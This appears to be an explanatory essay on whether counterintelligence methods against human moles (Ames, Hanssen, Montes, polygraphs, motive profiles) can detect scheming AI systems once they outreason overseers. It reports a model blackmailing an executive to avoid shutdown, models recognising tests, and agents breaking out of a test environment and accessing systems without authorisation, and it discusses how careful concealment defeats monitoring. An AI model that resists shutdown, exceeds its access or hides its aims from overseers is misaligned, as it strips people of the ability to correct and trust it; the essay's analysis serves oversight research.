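# Cognitive parity between mole and mole hunter, and its loss with superhuman AI

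## What cognitive parity between mole and mole hunter means

Counterintelligence protects a state against the spies and saboteurs of other states. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2023) for national security defines it as the information that agencies gather and the activities they conduct against espionage, sabotage and assassination "by or on behalf of foreign governments", foreign organisations or foreign persons, and against international terrorism. Much of this work targets foreign officers and their networks, but one branch hunts for moles among the service's own staff.

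A mole, or penetration agent, is a trusted member of an organisation who secretly serves an adversary. John le Carré made the word famous in *Tinker, Tailor, Soldier, Spy* (1974), but Merriam-Webster dates it to the 1920s, in the narrower sense of a spy who sets up a cover long before starting to spy. The wider sense fits the known cases better. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what the vetting and monitoring of staff can teach about AI, reports that most known insiders turned after they had joined, rather than joining in order to infiltrate.

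A mole hunter tries to find out whether a service has a mole and who it is. The first question can be harder to settle than the second, because a service that searches and finds nothing cannot easily tell whether its staff are honest or a traitor is well hidden. Hunters often depend on people from the other side. A defector is a member of a hostile service who changes sides and brings its secrets, sometimes including clues to a mole. A double agent is controlled by one service while another believes it runs him, and he can feed the hunters falsehoods.

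### Equal reasoning and a shared psychology

Cognitive parity is rough equality between the hunter and the concealer (a human mole or an AI system that hides its aims or acts). It has two parts.

The first is equal reasoning power, meaning that neither side can regularly find or see through plans that the other cannot. A hunter may well miss what a mole is doing, but he would follow the scheme if a colleague explained it, and with more time he might have thought of it himself.

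The second part is a shared psychology, which lets each side predict the other by asking what it would do itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes a theory based on this habit, using the example of a chess player. To guess her opponent's next move, the player imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, decides what she would do, and attributes that decision to the opponent. She needs no general knowledge of human psychology because she uses her own mind to make the prediction. A hunter does the same when he asks where he would hide the money, and a mole does it when he asks what he would look for if he were the hunter.

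Simulation theory has a rival, the "theory-theory", which holds that people predict each other from a tacit body of knowledge about how minds work. Philosophers and psychologists still argue over which is right, but the answer makes little difference when one human hunts another, since either way the hunter gets usable predictions with almost no effort. But if the suspect's mind works differently from the hunter's, simulation gives wrong predictions, and the hunter has to fall back on theory, which someone must first build.

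### Three ways for the sides to be unequal

A reasoning gap exists when one side can find plans, or see through plans, that the other cannot. Chess is a clear example because both players see the whole board and have the same goal. A club player loses to a master because the master sees several moves ahead what a sacrifice will gain. Chess players measure such gaps with Elo ratings, which predict how often each player wins from the difference between their ratings. Equally rated players each expect half the available points, while a player rated 400 higher expects about ten out of every eleven.

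A modelling gap exists when one side predicts the other's thoughts and actions better than the other predicts it. Suppose a boy hides some marbles in his fist and a girl guesses whether the number is odd or even. If she notices that he always switches between odd and even after losing a round, she will win most of his marbles, even if she is no cleverer than he is in other respects.

One side has an information advantage when it knows facts that the other lacks, whatever their relative intelligence. While the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, a State Department official, the FBI agent Robert Hanssen told his handlers in the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, about the case. A warning reached Bloch, and the FBI never gathered enough evidence to charge him. Hanssen did not have to out-think anybody, because he knew about the investigation and his colleagues did not know he was a spy.

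Of these three, only the reasoning gap and the modelling gap break cognitive parity. An information advantage is compatible with parity, and human moles usually had one. They knew that there was a mole, had legitimate access, and understood the organisation's security arrangements, sometimes because they helped to run them. Parity therefore did not make the contest even. Moles went undetected for years against investigators who were their intellectual equals, so human counterintelligence already had clear limits before AI.

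Parity between humans is also only rough. Kim Philby, who headed the anti-Soviet section of Britain's MI6 while he worked for Moscow, may well have understood his investigators better than they understood him. The evidence also comes only from moles who were discovered. Martin and Mercer think that the best insiders may never be, and that organisations underestimate the problem because they take a lack of evidence as proof that they have no such insiders. If a few human moles did out-reason their hunters completely, they are probably missing from the histories. Still, mole and hunter were both human, often came from the same service, and had learned the same trade there, which limited how much their abilities could differ. There is no comparable limit on the difference between a person and an AI system.

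### Scheming, and the dispute about it

With AI systems, the counterpart of the mole hunter is the overseer, meaning the people, institutions and tools that check whether a system can be trusted. The counterpart of the mole's double life is scheming, also called deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves as its developers want in order to hide and protect different aims. Making a mistake or openly breaking a rule does not count as scheming, because neither uses good behaviour as a cover.

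Whether any deployed model schemes is disputed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the best-known experiment in June 2025. Melissa Graves (2026) retells it in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, an essay for the national-security site Lawfare. Anthropic gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account, where it found that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in similar set-ups, and most showed some propensity to blackmail.

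The experiment shows that models can turn their access against the organisation they work for. It is weaker evidence of scheming, because a blackmail threat is an open act addressed to the victim, and the researchers had built the situation to invite it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that many of the most alarming cases come from staged tests of this kind and are easy to misread. According to Graves, Anthropic later attributed the behaviour to the decades of fiction Claude had absorbed about machines that resist shutdown. By May 2026 the company was reporting a blackmail rate near zero for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

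That figure is less reassuring if a model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, because it could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Graves describes work in which Anthropic examined two newer Claude models with an interpretability tool, which reads what a model represents or computes from its internal activity. The results suggested that the models believed they were being tested more often than they admitted in their written answers. This doesn't prove scheming either, but it does mean that a clean test result is weaker evidence than it seems.

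The question is unsettled, and Martin and Mercer have written on both sides of it. In January 2025, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, their commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute, reported that researchers had found existing models capable of scheming. A few months later, their *I'm Sorry Dave* argued that misleading output from a language model is not scheming, because such models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. The second argument seems weak under the definition above, which concerns the purpose of a system's good behaviour and does not require consciousness.

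Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes two later cases in which AI agents exceeded their authority and caused real harm outside a simulation. In June 2026, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government Medicare statistics portal. In July, agents broke out of a controlled test with reduced safeguards and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither account establishes that the agents had earlier behaved well as a cover.

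### The case for treating AI systems as insiders

The people who want to apply counterintelligence to AI mostly do not rest their case on scheming. They rest it on access.

Graves, who teaches intelligence and security studies at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, starts with how intelligence agencies are using AI. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years the agency would have AI co-workers built into its analytic platforms to help draft key judgments. Such a system determines which reports an analyst sees first and which she never sees, so it can distort a judgment without stealing anything. Graves argues that models occupy a position like an insider's, though she does not claim that they are spies and grants that they are not motivated by money, ideology or ego. The institution has given them access and some discretion, cannot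 easily see how they reach their output, and still has to decide whether to trust them.

She limits counterintelligence fairly tightly to cases where a system with trusted access and some freedom of action can shape what the institution believes. She treats a model that invents a fact as an accuracy problem and one that an outsider breaks into as a cybersecurity problem. For counterintelligence cases, she proposes an officer inside the agency who would track which data each AI agent touched and which reports it influenced. The officer would also recheck each model periodically, as agencies do with cleared staff, and if one proved unreliable, would work out which past judgments to reopen.

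A second, more formal case comes from *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a June memo from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The memo reduces official US definitions of insider risk to two elements. An insider has authorised access to something valuable, and takes actions that can damage national security, whether on purpose or not. The memo argues that AI models meet both. Models now run on classified Department of War networks, and in research settings they have leaked information, sabotaged tasks and tried to disable their own oversight. The memo concludes that the insider risk from AI is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind.

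They acknowledge that behaviour in adversarial tests may not appear in deployment. Their argument still holds because the official definition also covers unwitting harm, so an AI model that leaks a classified file by mistake is an insider risk, just as a careless clerk is.

According to the memo, existing programmes do not cover such systems, since most of the rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel". There are signs that this is changing. In a survey of 600 security chiefs reported by Help Net Security, 78% said they include AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk, though the survey comes from Trellix, a security vendor with an interest in the result. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* describes a 2026 federal guide to insider threats that puts more weight on controlling access. That is useful for AI agents, but it is not a rule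 that counts them as insiders. The same article cites a bulletin from a Pentagon security agency in which 44% of the organisations surveyed could see little or nothing of what their AI agents were doing.

The analogy has one weakness unrelated to cognitive ability, which is that a mole serves an adversary and an AI system may not. The legal definition of counterintelligence assumes a foreign or terrorist adversary. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, notes that misalignment (the pursuit of objectives other than the intended ones) can emerge from training with no adversary involved, and may get worse as systems become more capable. Where no foreign service is involved, investigators have no paymaster to trace and no foreign file that names the mole. The FBI identified Hanssen with the help of evidence from a Russian source, but nobody could buy equivalent evidence about a model that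 had developed its aims on its own.

### What the analogy leaves open

Neither Graves nor the memo answers the parity question, which is whether methods that people developed against their equals still work on something more capable than the people using them.

In their memo, Pistillo and colleagues recommend adapting measures that agencies already use on staff, such as continuous evaluation and monitoring, and adding adversarial testing of the models. But an AI can do the same damage as a human insider, and the same methods may still not find both. An adversarial test works if the testers can devise a situation that would bring out the bad behaviour and the model does not recognise it as a test. Testers can reasonably hope for both when the model is their equal, but they cannot assume either when it reasons further than they do.

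Graves comes closer, observing that a monitoring channel works only to the extent that the subject can't put on an act for it, so the value of any check depends on how capable the subject is. She does not extend this to a subject more capable than the people who built the channel. Her answer is that models, unlike human officers, can be inspected from the inside, because their keepers can pause them, copy them and probe their internal activity. This gives overseers a real advantage that human mole hunters never had, but how far it makes up for a reasoning gap is a separate question.

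In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer predict that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones, for reasons that fit the distinctions above quite well. An AI insider would work faster and take in far more material, which suggests a reasoning gap. Its training data probably included every published insider case, so it would know the hunters' methods. People would also find it hard to understand because it is so strange, which is one half of a modelling gap.

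The other half would be an AI system's ability to predict people, which would not require it to resemble them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an imaginary "super-reasoner" who pictures a banana by applying detailed knowledge of how vision works, without using her own visual system. An AI system trained on an enormous amount of human writing might predict its overseers in a similar way, while they would have no likeness to rely on and little theory to help them predict it.

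This has been argued but not measured, and some considerations point the other way. Martin and Mercer note that flattery and politeness have improved the output of language models, so human intuitions about them have some value. They also note that a model can be put through any number of automated tests, so evaluating one might take a day, while judging a person soundly takes far longer. A system can also be well ahead of its overseers in one respect and behind in another, so it makes little sense to ask whether parity has been lost in general.

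What a mole hunter must be able to do depends on the method. To notice that the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was living far beyond his salary, an investigator needed his financial records and some arithmetic. To catch him out in an interview, the investigator would have had to judge his answers better than he could prepare them. A more intelligent suspect is immediately harder to catch out in an interview, but the financial check becomes harder only if the suspect uses that intelligence to keep the money out of the records.

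## How moles in American intelligence were caught

The American record is detailed enough to check how often investigators caught a spy by out-thinking him and how often they had evidence like Ames's bank statements. Researchers have compiled two large collections of cases from the 1940s onward. Official inquiries have also reviewed the hunts for Ames, Hanssen and Ana Montes, a Pentagon analyst who worked for Cuba.

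### The spies who failed at once

Taylor and Snow's *Cold War Spies* (1997) collected public information on 139 Americans whom the government had charged with spying during or just after the Cold War. Among the spies it detected from 1945 to 1977, the government caught 23% at their first attempt. The share was 38% for those detected from 1978 on. Both figures leave out people who defected and got away.

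Many of these first attempts were easy to detect. Since 1976, at least 16 of the 139 had phoned or walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell secrets. The FBI, which was monitoring the embassy's calls, met them, bought what they had and arrested them. The army demoted Daniel Richardson from tank instructor to tool-room manager in 1987 for lateness. He phoned the embassy soon afterwards and ended up handing tank circuitry to FBI agents posing as the KGB. Another man threw classified papers over the embassy wall with a note asking for money, but the Soviets thought the package was a bomb and called the fire department. Robert Haguewood told a stranger in a bar, who was an off-duty policeman, that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets.

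Taylor and Snow were amazed at the poor tradecraft (the practical skills of secret work) in many of their cases. Even trained men such as Ames made foolish mistakes, which Taylor and Snow tentatively attribute to overconfidence. They also worry that an especially acute spy with good tradecraft "might be very difficult to catch". They mention this only in passing and offer no evidence for it, but it bears more directly on parity than anything else in the article.

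Taylor and Snow credit much of the rise from 23% to 38% to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The act set up a secret court that could authorise wiretaps on suspected foreign agents, and it made the resulting evidence much easier to use at trial. Attorneys general had approved an average of 177 national security surveillances a year between 1965 and 1974, and the new court approved about 530 a year between 1980 and 1994. The timing fits this explanation, but they concede that they cannot document what the act contributed to particular cases.

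A larger set of cases suggests another explanation. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analysed 209 offenders in a database kept by PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, and grouped them by when they began spying.

| Began spying | People | Intercepted before passing anything | Spied for five years or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
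| 1947–1979 | 68 | 6 (9%) | 25 (37%) |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 29 (39%) | 19 (26%) |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 19 (28%) | 12 (18%) |

Herbig attributes the jump in the 1980s to young enlisted servicemen who volunteered for the money and usually failed. If she is right, part of the improvement Taylor and Snow saw came from worse spies rather than better hunters. The two collections share many cases, so neither is an independent check on the other. They also count slightly different things, since a man the FBI caught at his first attempt may already have handed something over. Herbig's 209 include some leakers and people who broke export controls, though most committed espionage in the ordinary sense.

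Herbig may be premature in calling the steady fall in long spying careers "heartening" for counterespionage. A skilled spy who began in 2008 could easily have been undiscovered when the data ended in 2015, and she mentions earlier spies who came to light only after her centre's previous report in 2008. The 18% in the last row will probably rise as more such cases emerge.

Across all three groups, the authorities stopped 54 people (26%) before they had passed anything, and 56 (27%) spied for at least five years. Many of the 54 were embassy callers, whose cases show almost nothing about how a service finds a competent mole who is already at work. Individual hunts are better evidence on that question.

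### Aldrich Ames

Ames began as clumsily as the men the FBI arrested. On 16 April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and left an envelope offering information for $50,000. But he ran the CIA's counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, and his superiors had approved his meetings with Sergey Chuvakhin, an embassy official he was supposed to be assessing as a possible recruit. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he gave Chuvakhin documents in June that identified more than ten of the best American sources in the Soviet services.

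The first evidence of a mole was the loss of agents. From the autumn of 1985, the CIA learned that one after another had been arrested in Moscow or recalled there. A defector had just exposed a former CIA trainee, Edward Lee Howard, as a Soviet source, which seemed to explain the losses. Howard fled in September. But by the end of the year, the officers who ran Soviet operations realized that he had never known about several of the lost agents. He could plausibly account for fewer than half of the 20-odd operations that failed.

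The hunters' reasoning about the KGB then misled them. The CIA's professional spy-catchers assumed that if the KGB had a source inside the agency, it would protect him by not arresting everyone he named at once. The KGB did arrest them all at once, so the best evidence of a mole looked to the spy-catchers like something a service with a mole would avoid. KGB officers later told Ames that they regretted the danger to him but thought their political leaders had felt they had little choice.

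Investigators explored other explanations for the lost cases. The CIA ran tests to see whether the KGB was reading its communications, but the KGB didn't respond. A senior official reviewed the cases and concluded that each had problems of its own. In 1987 the investigators spent months on Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard suspected of letting the KGB into the Moscow embassy, before deciding that he hadn't.

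The KGB encouraged the confusion. It spread word among its own staff that Howard was to blame, and fed false explanations to people Ames had identified as working for the CIA. It made arrested agents appear free, in one case by having one contact someone in the United States. In June 1988 it sent one of its officers to the CIA with a story that five of the agents had been lost through poor tradecraft, and analysts spent about two years working on that story. CIA staff had suspected a pattern of diversions since late 1986, but the committee found that even recognising a ploy brought them no closer to concluding that the KGB was protecting a mole.

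The first information that pointed to Ames came in November 1989, when a colleague told the counterintelligence staff that Ames had left for a posting in Rome with little money and come back rich. Ames had let people believe that his Colombian wife, Rosario, had family money, but the colleague knew the couple well enough to know otherwise. An investigator found that Ames had bought a $540,000 house with no sign of a mortgage, and Treasury records showed three large cash transactions. Then the investigator went on a two-month training course, and nobody took over the work. When he returned, his superiors sent him abroad to follow other leads. The investigator had also recently spent a year on another employee who was spending far beyond his salary, and had found that the money was a spouse's inheritance, which must have made Ames's story easier to believe.

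The checks that depended on judging Ames himself went in his favour. He took polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 (the next section covers the accuracy of such tests). In the first, he reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had approached him, but the examiner accepted his explanation that he worked on Soviet matters and worried about such approaches. In the second, he reacted to a question about contacts with foreigners, but passed when a different examiner repeated the test four days later. A background inquiry in 1991 collected remarks about his spending, and one colleague said he would not be surprised if Ames proved to be a spy. The security officer who assessed the inquiry saw no counterintelligence implications. Ames had a letter notarised that presented the house as a gift from his mother-in-law, in case anybody asked about it, but nobody did.

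The hunt picked up again in 1991, when the CIA and the FBI formed a joint team and listed the 198 CIA employees with access to the lost cases. The team chose 29 to investigate first, a selection its members admitted was more art than science. The CIA members, who knew many of the names, went partly by which officers had problems or gave off "some kind of vibes", while the FBI members relied mainly on access. Ames was on everyone's list, although some members suspected others more. When the team interviewed him in November, he twice volunteered that he had once left his safe unlocked. He seems to have meant this as an innocent explanation for the losses, but it apparently made the team more suspicious.

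In 1992 the CIA obtained Ames's bank and credit card records, which showed about $1 million in transfers and more than $500,000 in cash since 1985, none of it from his salary. Ames had kept individual cash deposits below $10,000 so that his banks would not have to report them, but the banks had still kept the records. One member of the team had built a chronology of his activities, which came to include his meetings with Chuvakhin. Ames had never reported many of these meetings, but the FBI's Washington field office had them on file. Many of the deposits matched the dates of the meetings, which settled the matter. Until then, the money could have come from his wife's family, or from smuggling drugs or emeralds.

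The FBI took over the investigation of Aldrich Ames in 1993. Agents tapped his telephone and found a torn note in his rubbish about a meeting in Bogotá. They searched his house and found computer files about his dealings with the KGB. They arrested him in February 1994, nearly nine years after he had walked into the Soviet embassy.

### Robert Hanssen

After Ames's arrest, the FBI kept looking for another mole. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) concluded that from the outset the bureau had focused on "the wrong suspect at the wrong agency". The FBI had decided early that the mole worked at the CIA, and it pursued one officer there at length.

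That officer was Brian Kelley, and published accounts of his case show how an inference about a mole's mind can go wrong. Kelley passed a polygraph. When the FBI sent a man posing as a Russian to offer him an escape, he reported the visit to his superiors, as an honest officer should. Because his pursuers believed the mole was exceptionally skilled, they took such results as signs of his skill, which made it very hard for him to produce any evidence of innocence.

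Hanssen did not look like a spy to his colleagues. He had six children, went to Mass every day, held strong anti-Communist views and did not spend conspicuously. But he repeatedly disclosed secrets to people with no need to know them, and when the FBI's computer specialists caught him trying to install password-breaking software, he said he had wanted to connect a colour printer. Deseret News' *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier*, a newspaper summary of the inspectors' findings, describes an earlier warning. In August 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported that Hanssen's wife had found an unexplained $5,000 in a drawer, but a supervisor dismissed the report.

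The FBI checked Hanssen so little that it is hard to say how well he would have stood up to better checks. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in 25 years the bureau never asked him to take a polygraph test or fill in a financial disclosure form, and it repeated his background investigation once.

The break came in 2000, when a former Russian intelligence officer sold the FBI material from the KGB's file on the mole. Hanssen had been careful never to tell the KGB his name, so it was not in the file, but the material included a tape of a telephone call between the mole and a KGB officer, and a plastic bag he had used to wrap documents. Agents who expected to hear Kelley on the tape recognised Hanssen's voice, and the laboratory found Hanssen's fingerprints on the bag. The FBI gave him a senior post at headquarters, where it could watch him. It arrested him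 on 18 February 2001, just after he left a package of secrets for the Russians under a footbridge in a Virginia park.

### Ana Montes

Montes's finances could not have exposed her, because she spied out of conviction and Cuba paid her little beyond expenses. According to the Defense Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department. The next year she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she did well enough that George Tenet, then the country's second most senior intelligence official, gave her a certificate of distinction.

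In 1996 a colleague of Montes told a security officer that he thought she might be under Cuban influence. He based this on her behaviour and a feeling that something was wrong, and had no document or payment as evidence. The security officer interviewed her, but she admitted nothing, and he filed his notes away.

Four years later he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington. The bureau had a few details, reportedly from intercepted Cuban communications, including a visit by the agent to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. He compared them with his agency's records, found that Montes fitted, and remembered the interview. FBI agents then followed her, secretly searched her flat and recovered messages to and from the Cubans from her laptop. They wanted to wait until she led them to her Cuban contact, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 she was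 about to see American war plans, so they arrested her on 21 September.

The Defense Department Office of Inspector General judged that the investigation was "a model of efficiency and effectiveness" once she became a suspect. By then she had been spying for more than 16 years, so the difficult part had been identifying her among the agency's many analysts.

### What each step depended on

Investigators in these hunts got their evidence by inferring something about the mole's mind, exploiting a mistake, finding a physical or financial trace, or hearing from a source on the other side. Some steps combine two of these methods, and mistakes and traces overlap, since most mistakes matter because they leave a trace.

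| Hunt | Step | What it depended on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ames | Arrests in Moscow alert the CIA, 1985–86 | Trace: the damage itself |
| Ames | Colleague reports his new wealth, 1989 | Mistake: conspicuous spending |
| Ames | Team cuts 198 names to 29, 1991 | Trace (records of access), with some inference about character |
| Ames | Bank deposits match meetings, 1992 | Financial trace |
| Ames | Searches of rubbish and house, 1993 | Mistake: he kept or threw away notes |
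| Hanssen | FBI pursues Kelley | Inference about the mole's mind, which was wrong |
| Hanssen | FBI buys the KGB's file, 2000 | Source on the other side |
| Hanssen | Voice and fingerprints name him | Mistake that left physical traces |
| Montes | Colleague voices suspicion, 1996 | Inference about her mind, which was right |
| Montes | FBI learns of an unnamed agent | Source on the other side |
| Montes | Records of travel and access fit her, 2000 | Trace |
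| Montes | FBI copies her laptop, 2001 | Mistake that left a trace |

Reasoning about the mole's mind never identified anybody without other evidence. It came closest in the Montes case. The colleague's correct suspicion produced no result for four years, but it gave the security officer a name to test when the FBI's details arrived. In the Kelley case, such reasoning did real harm. In the Ames case, it helped produce a shortlist that included Ames and several innocent people.

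The hunters needed persistence and some imagination. Somebody had to think of comparing Ames's lunches with his bank statements, and then find the FBI field office records that completed the list of lunches. But nobody had to guess what Ames was thinking or plan further ahead than he did.

The closest thing to a contest of wits was between the CIA and the KGB in the late 1980s. The KGB did better, which set the mole hunters back several years. But this doesn't obviously show that the KGB reasoned better, because it had an informant inside the CIA. Ames helped debrief Vitaly Yurchenko, the defector who had exposed Howard, and told Moscow everything Yurchenko said.

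### Why the record cannot give a detection rate

The record includes only spies who were caught, which creates a selection effect. Any trait that makes detection more likely, such as carelessness, will be more common among known spies than among all spies.

Suppose a country has 100 careless spies and 100 careful ones, and its hunters catch 80 of the careless and 10 of the careful. A historian who studies the 90 known cases will find that 89% were careless, although only half of all the spies were. Now suppose the country had 1,000 careful spies instead of 100, and the hunters still caught only 10 of them. The historian would have the same 90 cases. The hunters caught 45% of all spies in the first scenario and about 8% in the second, but the historian could not tell from the files which scenario was true.

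The percentages from both collections therefore describe how far known spies got before somebody stopped them, not a new spy's chance of being stopped. Taylor and Snow state that their data omit undetected traitors, and Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more cases, some that the government has not made public and some that nobody has uncovered.

The unpublished cases also bias the record of how spies appear to have been caught. Governments conceal the sources and methods that led to an arrest, while a spy's blunders are safe to publish and make good newspaper stories. Taylor and Snow give the example of Julius Rosenberg, whom prosecutors tried without using the most damaging evidence against him because it would have exposed a secret method. So the record probably understates the role of informants and intercepted messages and overstates the role of stupidity.

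Ames, Hanssen and Montes are an unusual sample too. Congress asked for inquiries into them because they had done so much damage for so long, and a mole caught by a routine check within a year rarely gets a long public report. But their cases show, as the larger collections can't, how hunters eventually reached people who had survived the ordinary checks. Calculating a real detection rate would require a list of spies compiled without regard to whether they had been caught, such as the other side's complete payroll.

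### Taking the mistakes away

One way to judge what would happen with a more careful concealer is to remove the mistakes from each hunt and see what remains.

If Ames had not bought the house and the cars, his colleague would have had nothing to report in 1989. His name would still have been among the 198, because he could not have betrayed those agents without access to their files. But of its 29 priority names, the joint team chose only his for a financial inquiry, apparently because only he had a known history of unexplained wealth. He could also have kept most of the money out of American and Swiss banks. The KGB had promised him $2 million, which it would hold for him. If he had left everything in Moscow until he retired, there would have been few deposits to match.

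Hanssen made fewer mistakes of this kind, but the KGB's file still exposed him through one telephone call and one plastic bag. Had he avoided both, the FBI would have had to work from the rest of the file, such as which documents the mole had supplied and when. That might well have been enough eventually, but identifying him would have been slower and less certain. In Montes's case the clue came from the Cuban side, and she could do little about how carefully the Cubans handled facts about her.

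Careful concealment first deprives the hunters of tips from colleagues and much of the physical evidence. The damage, access records, and sources on the other side depend less on the concealer's own conduct, but they don't fully make up for the loss. Damage shows that something is wrong but not who did it, and access records produced a list of 198 names. Only a source on the other side could take the hunters most of the way to identifying the mole. As the previous section noted, an AI system that had developed its aims in training would not be working for another side, so there would be no such source.

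A more intelligent concealer would not necessarily be more careful. Ames understood bank reporting rules and had his false gift letter ready, so he could plan against an investigation. But he also bought a second Jaguar, which he later considered the one time he had flaunted his money. At a conference in Turkey in 1993, he let his boss play games on a laptop that was full of classified cables and had a file named after his KGB handler. These mistakes came from vanity and habit, and he was often drunk. Better reasoning might not have prevented them, and a concealer with no taste for cars or drink could avoid them without being any cleverer than Ames. The carelessness of human spies is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI system would be careful or careless.

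The hunters could also have done more than the record suggests. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found "gross negligence" in the CIA's handling of Ames, and both he and Hanssen lasted as long as they did partly because their agencies failed to follow up evidence already in hand. In the late 1990s Hanssen often searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address to see whether the bureau was investigating him. The system recorded his searches, but the FBI reviewed such records only after someone had made an allegation.

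## Reading the suspect: motives, interviews and the polygraph

Several of the oldest counterintelligence methods involve studying the suspect himself. Investigators ask what might drive a colleague to treason, watch how he answers questions, and record his pulse as he answers. In doing so, they assume that his mind and body work much like their own, so if parity gave mole hunters a large advantage, it should be evident in the results of these methods.

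### Motive profiles

A motive profile describes the kind of person who becomes a spy and why. Counterintelligence officers often sum up the usual motives as money, ideology, coercion and ego. A profile can help them choose where to start on a long list of people with access, and it helps colleagues recognize what to report. Profiling depends on the investigator and the spy sharing a psychology. For example, an investigator who has been in debt can imagine what debt might lead someone else to do.

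Taylor and Snow judged money to be the main motive for 55.4% of the 139 spies in their collection and ideology for 23.7%. They found only four cases of blackmail. Several of the early spies were communists, but only six people in the collection began spying for ideological reasons after 1980. Thomas Cavanagh was more typical of the 1980s. He was an engineer with money troubles who offered radar secrets to an FBI agent posing as a KGB officer.

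Profiles can mislead when motives change. Ideology was declining as a motive during the two decades that James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff. A reviewer of Taylor and Snow's article suggested that the CIA may have had trouble finding people like Ames while it was searching for people like Philby, a communist from his youth. Taylor and Snow present this as speculation, and it only partly explains the Ames case. Angleton left in 1974, eleven years before Ames walked into the Soviet embassy, and by the late 1980s the CIA was already investigating staff for unexplained wealth.

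Taylor and Snow's own article contains a better example of the same mistake. They wrote in 1997 that ideology had almost disappeared as a motive, and that only one purely ideological spy seemed to have started since 1984. Ana Montes had by then been spying for Cuba out of conviction for about twelve years. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, who according to Herbig spied for Cuba for three decades and took no money, were also still active. Anyone working from a profile of the known cases would have looked for debts and new cars and missed all three.

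Herbig's figures suggest that the mix of motives has since changed again. Money made up 45% of the motives she recorded for people who began spying in the 1980s, but 28% for those who began from 1990 on. The share for divided loyalties rose from 14% to 22%, though part of this rise probably comes from her including leakers and other offenders outside ordinary espionage, as she acknowledges. She also warns that ranking a person's motives is subjective. Ames, for example, needed $50,000 to pay his debts, but he later said that the money mattered to him as a sign that he "was not a failure".

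In a programme named Project Slammer, American intelligence agencies also interviewed and psychologically assessed convicted spies, and talked to people who had known them. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) describes most of these men as volunteers. When they began spying, the men thought they were special and deserved more than they had. They didn't consider themselves bad people, and they felt that security rules did not really apply to them. Some reasoned that if the information were important, somebody would have protected it better. Almost all had first thought of spying after they were in a position of trust.

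The spies said they had often told people close to them what they were doing, so former wives and lovers are worth interviewing. They also said they could easily explain away new wealth or foreign travel, because colleagues seldom asked and accepted the answers when they did. *Turning a Blind Eye to Spies* (Harper's, 1994) contains part of another Slammer report, about clues that co-workers and supervisors could have noticed. A former counterintelligence official leaked the report because he felt the CIA and other agencies were ignoring its lessons.

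The Slammer portrait is a weak way to pick out a spy, though. It describes only caught spies, and the interim report does not compare them with loyal employees. Many honest people think they deserve a promotion and that security briefings are a waste of time, and an agency probably employs far more such people than spies.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers whether the person is being truthful from how the readings change between questions, because the machine does not detect lies directly.

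The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is the most thorough review of whether the polygraph works. Its committee concluded that almost a century of research gave little reason to expect very high accuracy. A liar may fear failing the test, and this fear affects his readings, but an honest person can have the same fear. There is some evidence that innocent people react like liars when they know others think they are guilty.

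The committee drew on 57 studies, nearly all of which tested people about a specific incident, typically a mock crime. In such studies the polygraph separated lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". The committee thought it was almost certainly less accurate for screening a whole workforce. Screening questions are often broader than questions about an incident, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", and can be hard to answer even truthfully. An employee who once said too much at dinner may not know what to say when an examiner asks whether he has ever revealed classified information.

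Even so, it used a worked example whose assumptions favored the polygraph. An agency tests 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. The test has an accuracy index of 0.90, which roughly means that a random spy's readings look more deceptive than a random loyal employee's nine times out of ten. The agency can decide how suspicious a reading must be before someone fails. The last three rows of this table follow from the committee's figures.

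| | Low threshold for failing | High threshold for failing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spies who fail (out of 10) | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail (out of 9,990) | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who fail per spy found | about 200 | about 20 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

With the low threshold, the agency has to find 8 spies among the 1,606 people who failed. With the high threshold, it has only 41 people to investigate, but 8 of the 10 spies have passed. Passing then barely lowers an employee's chance of being a spy, from 0.1% to 0.08%.

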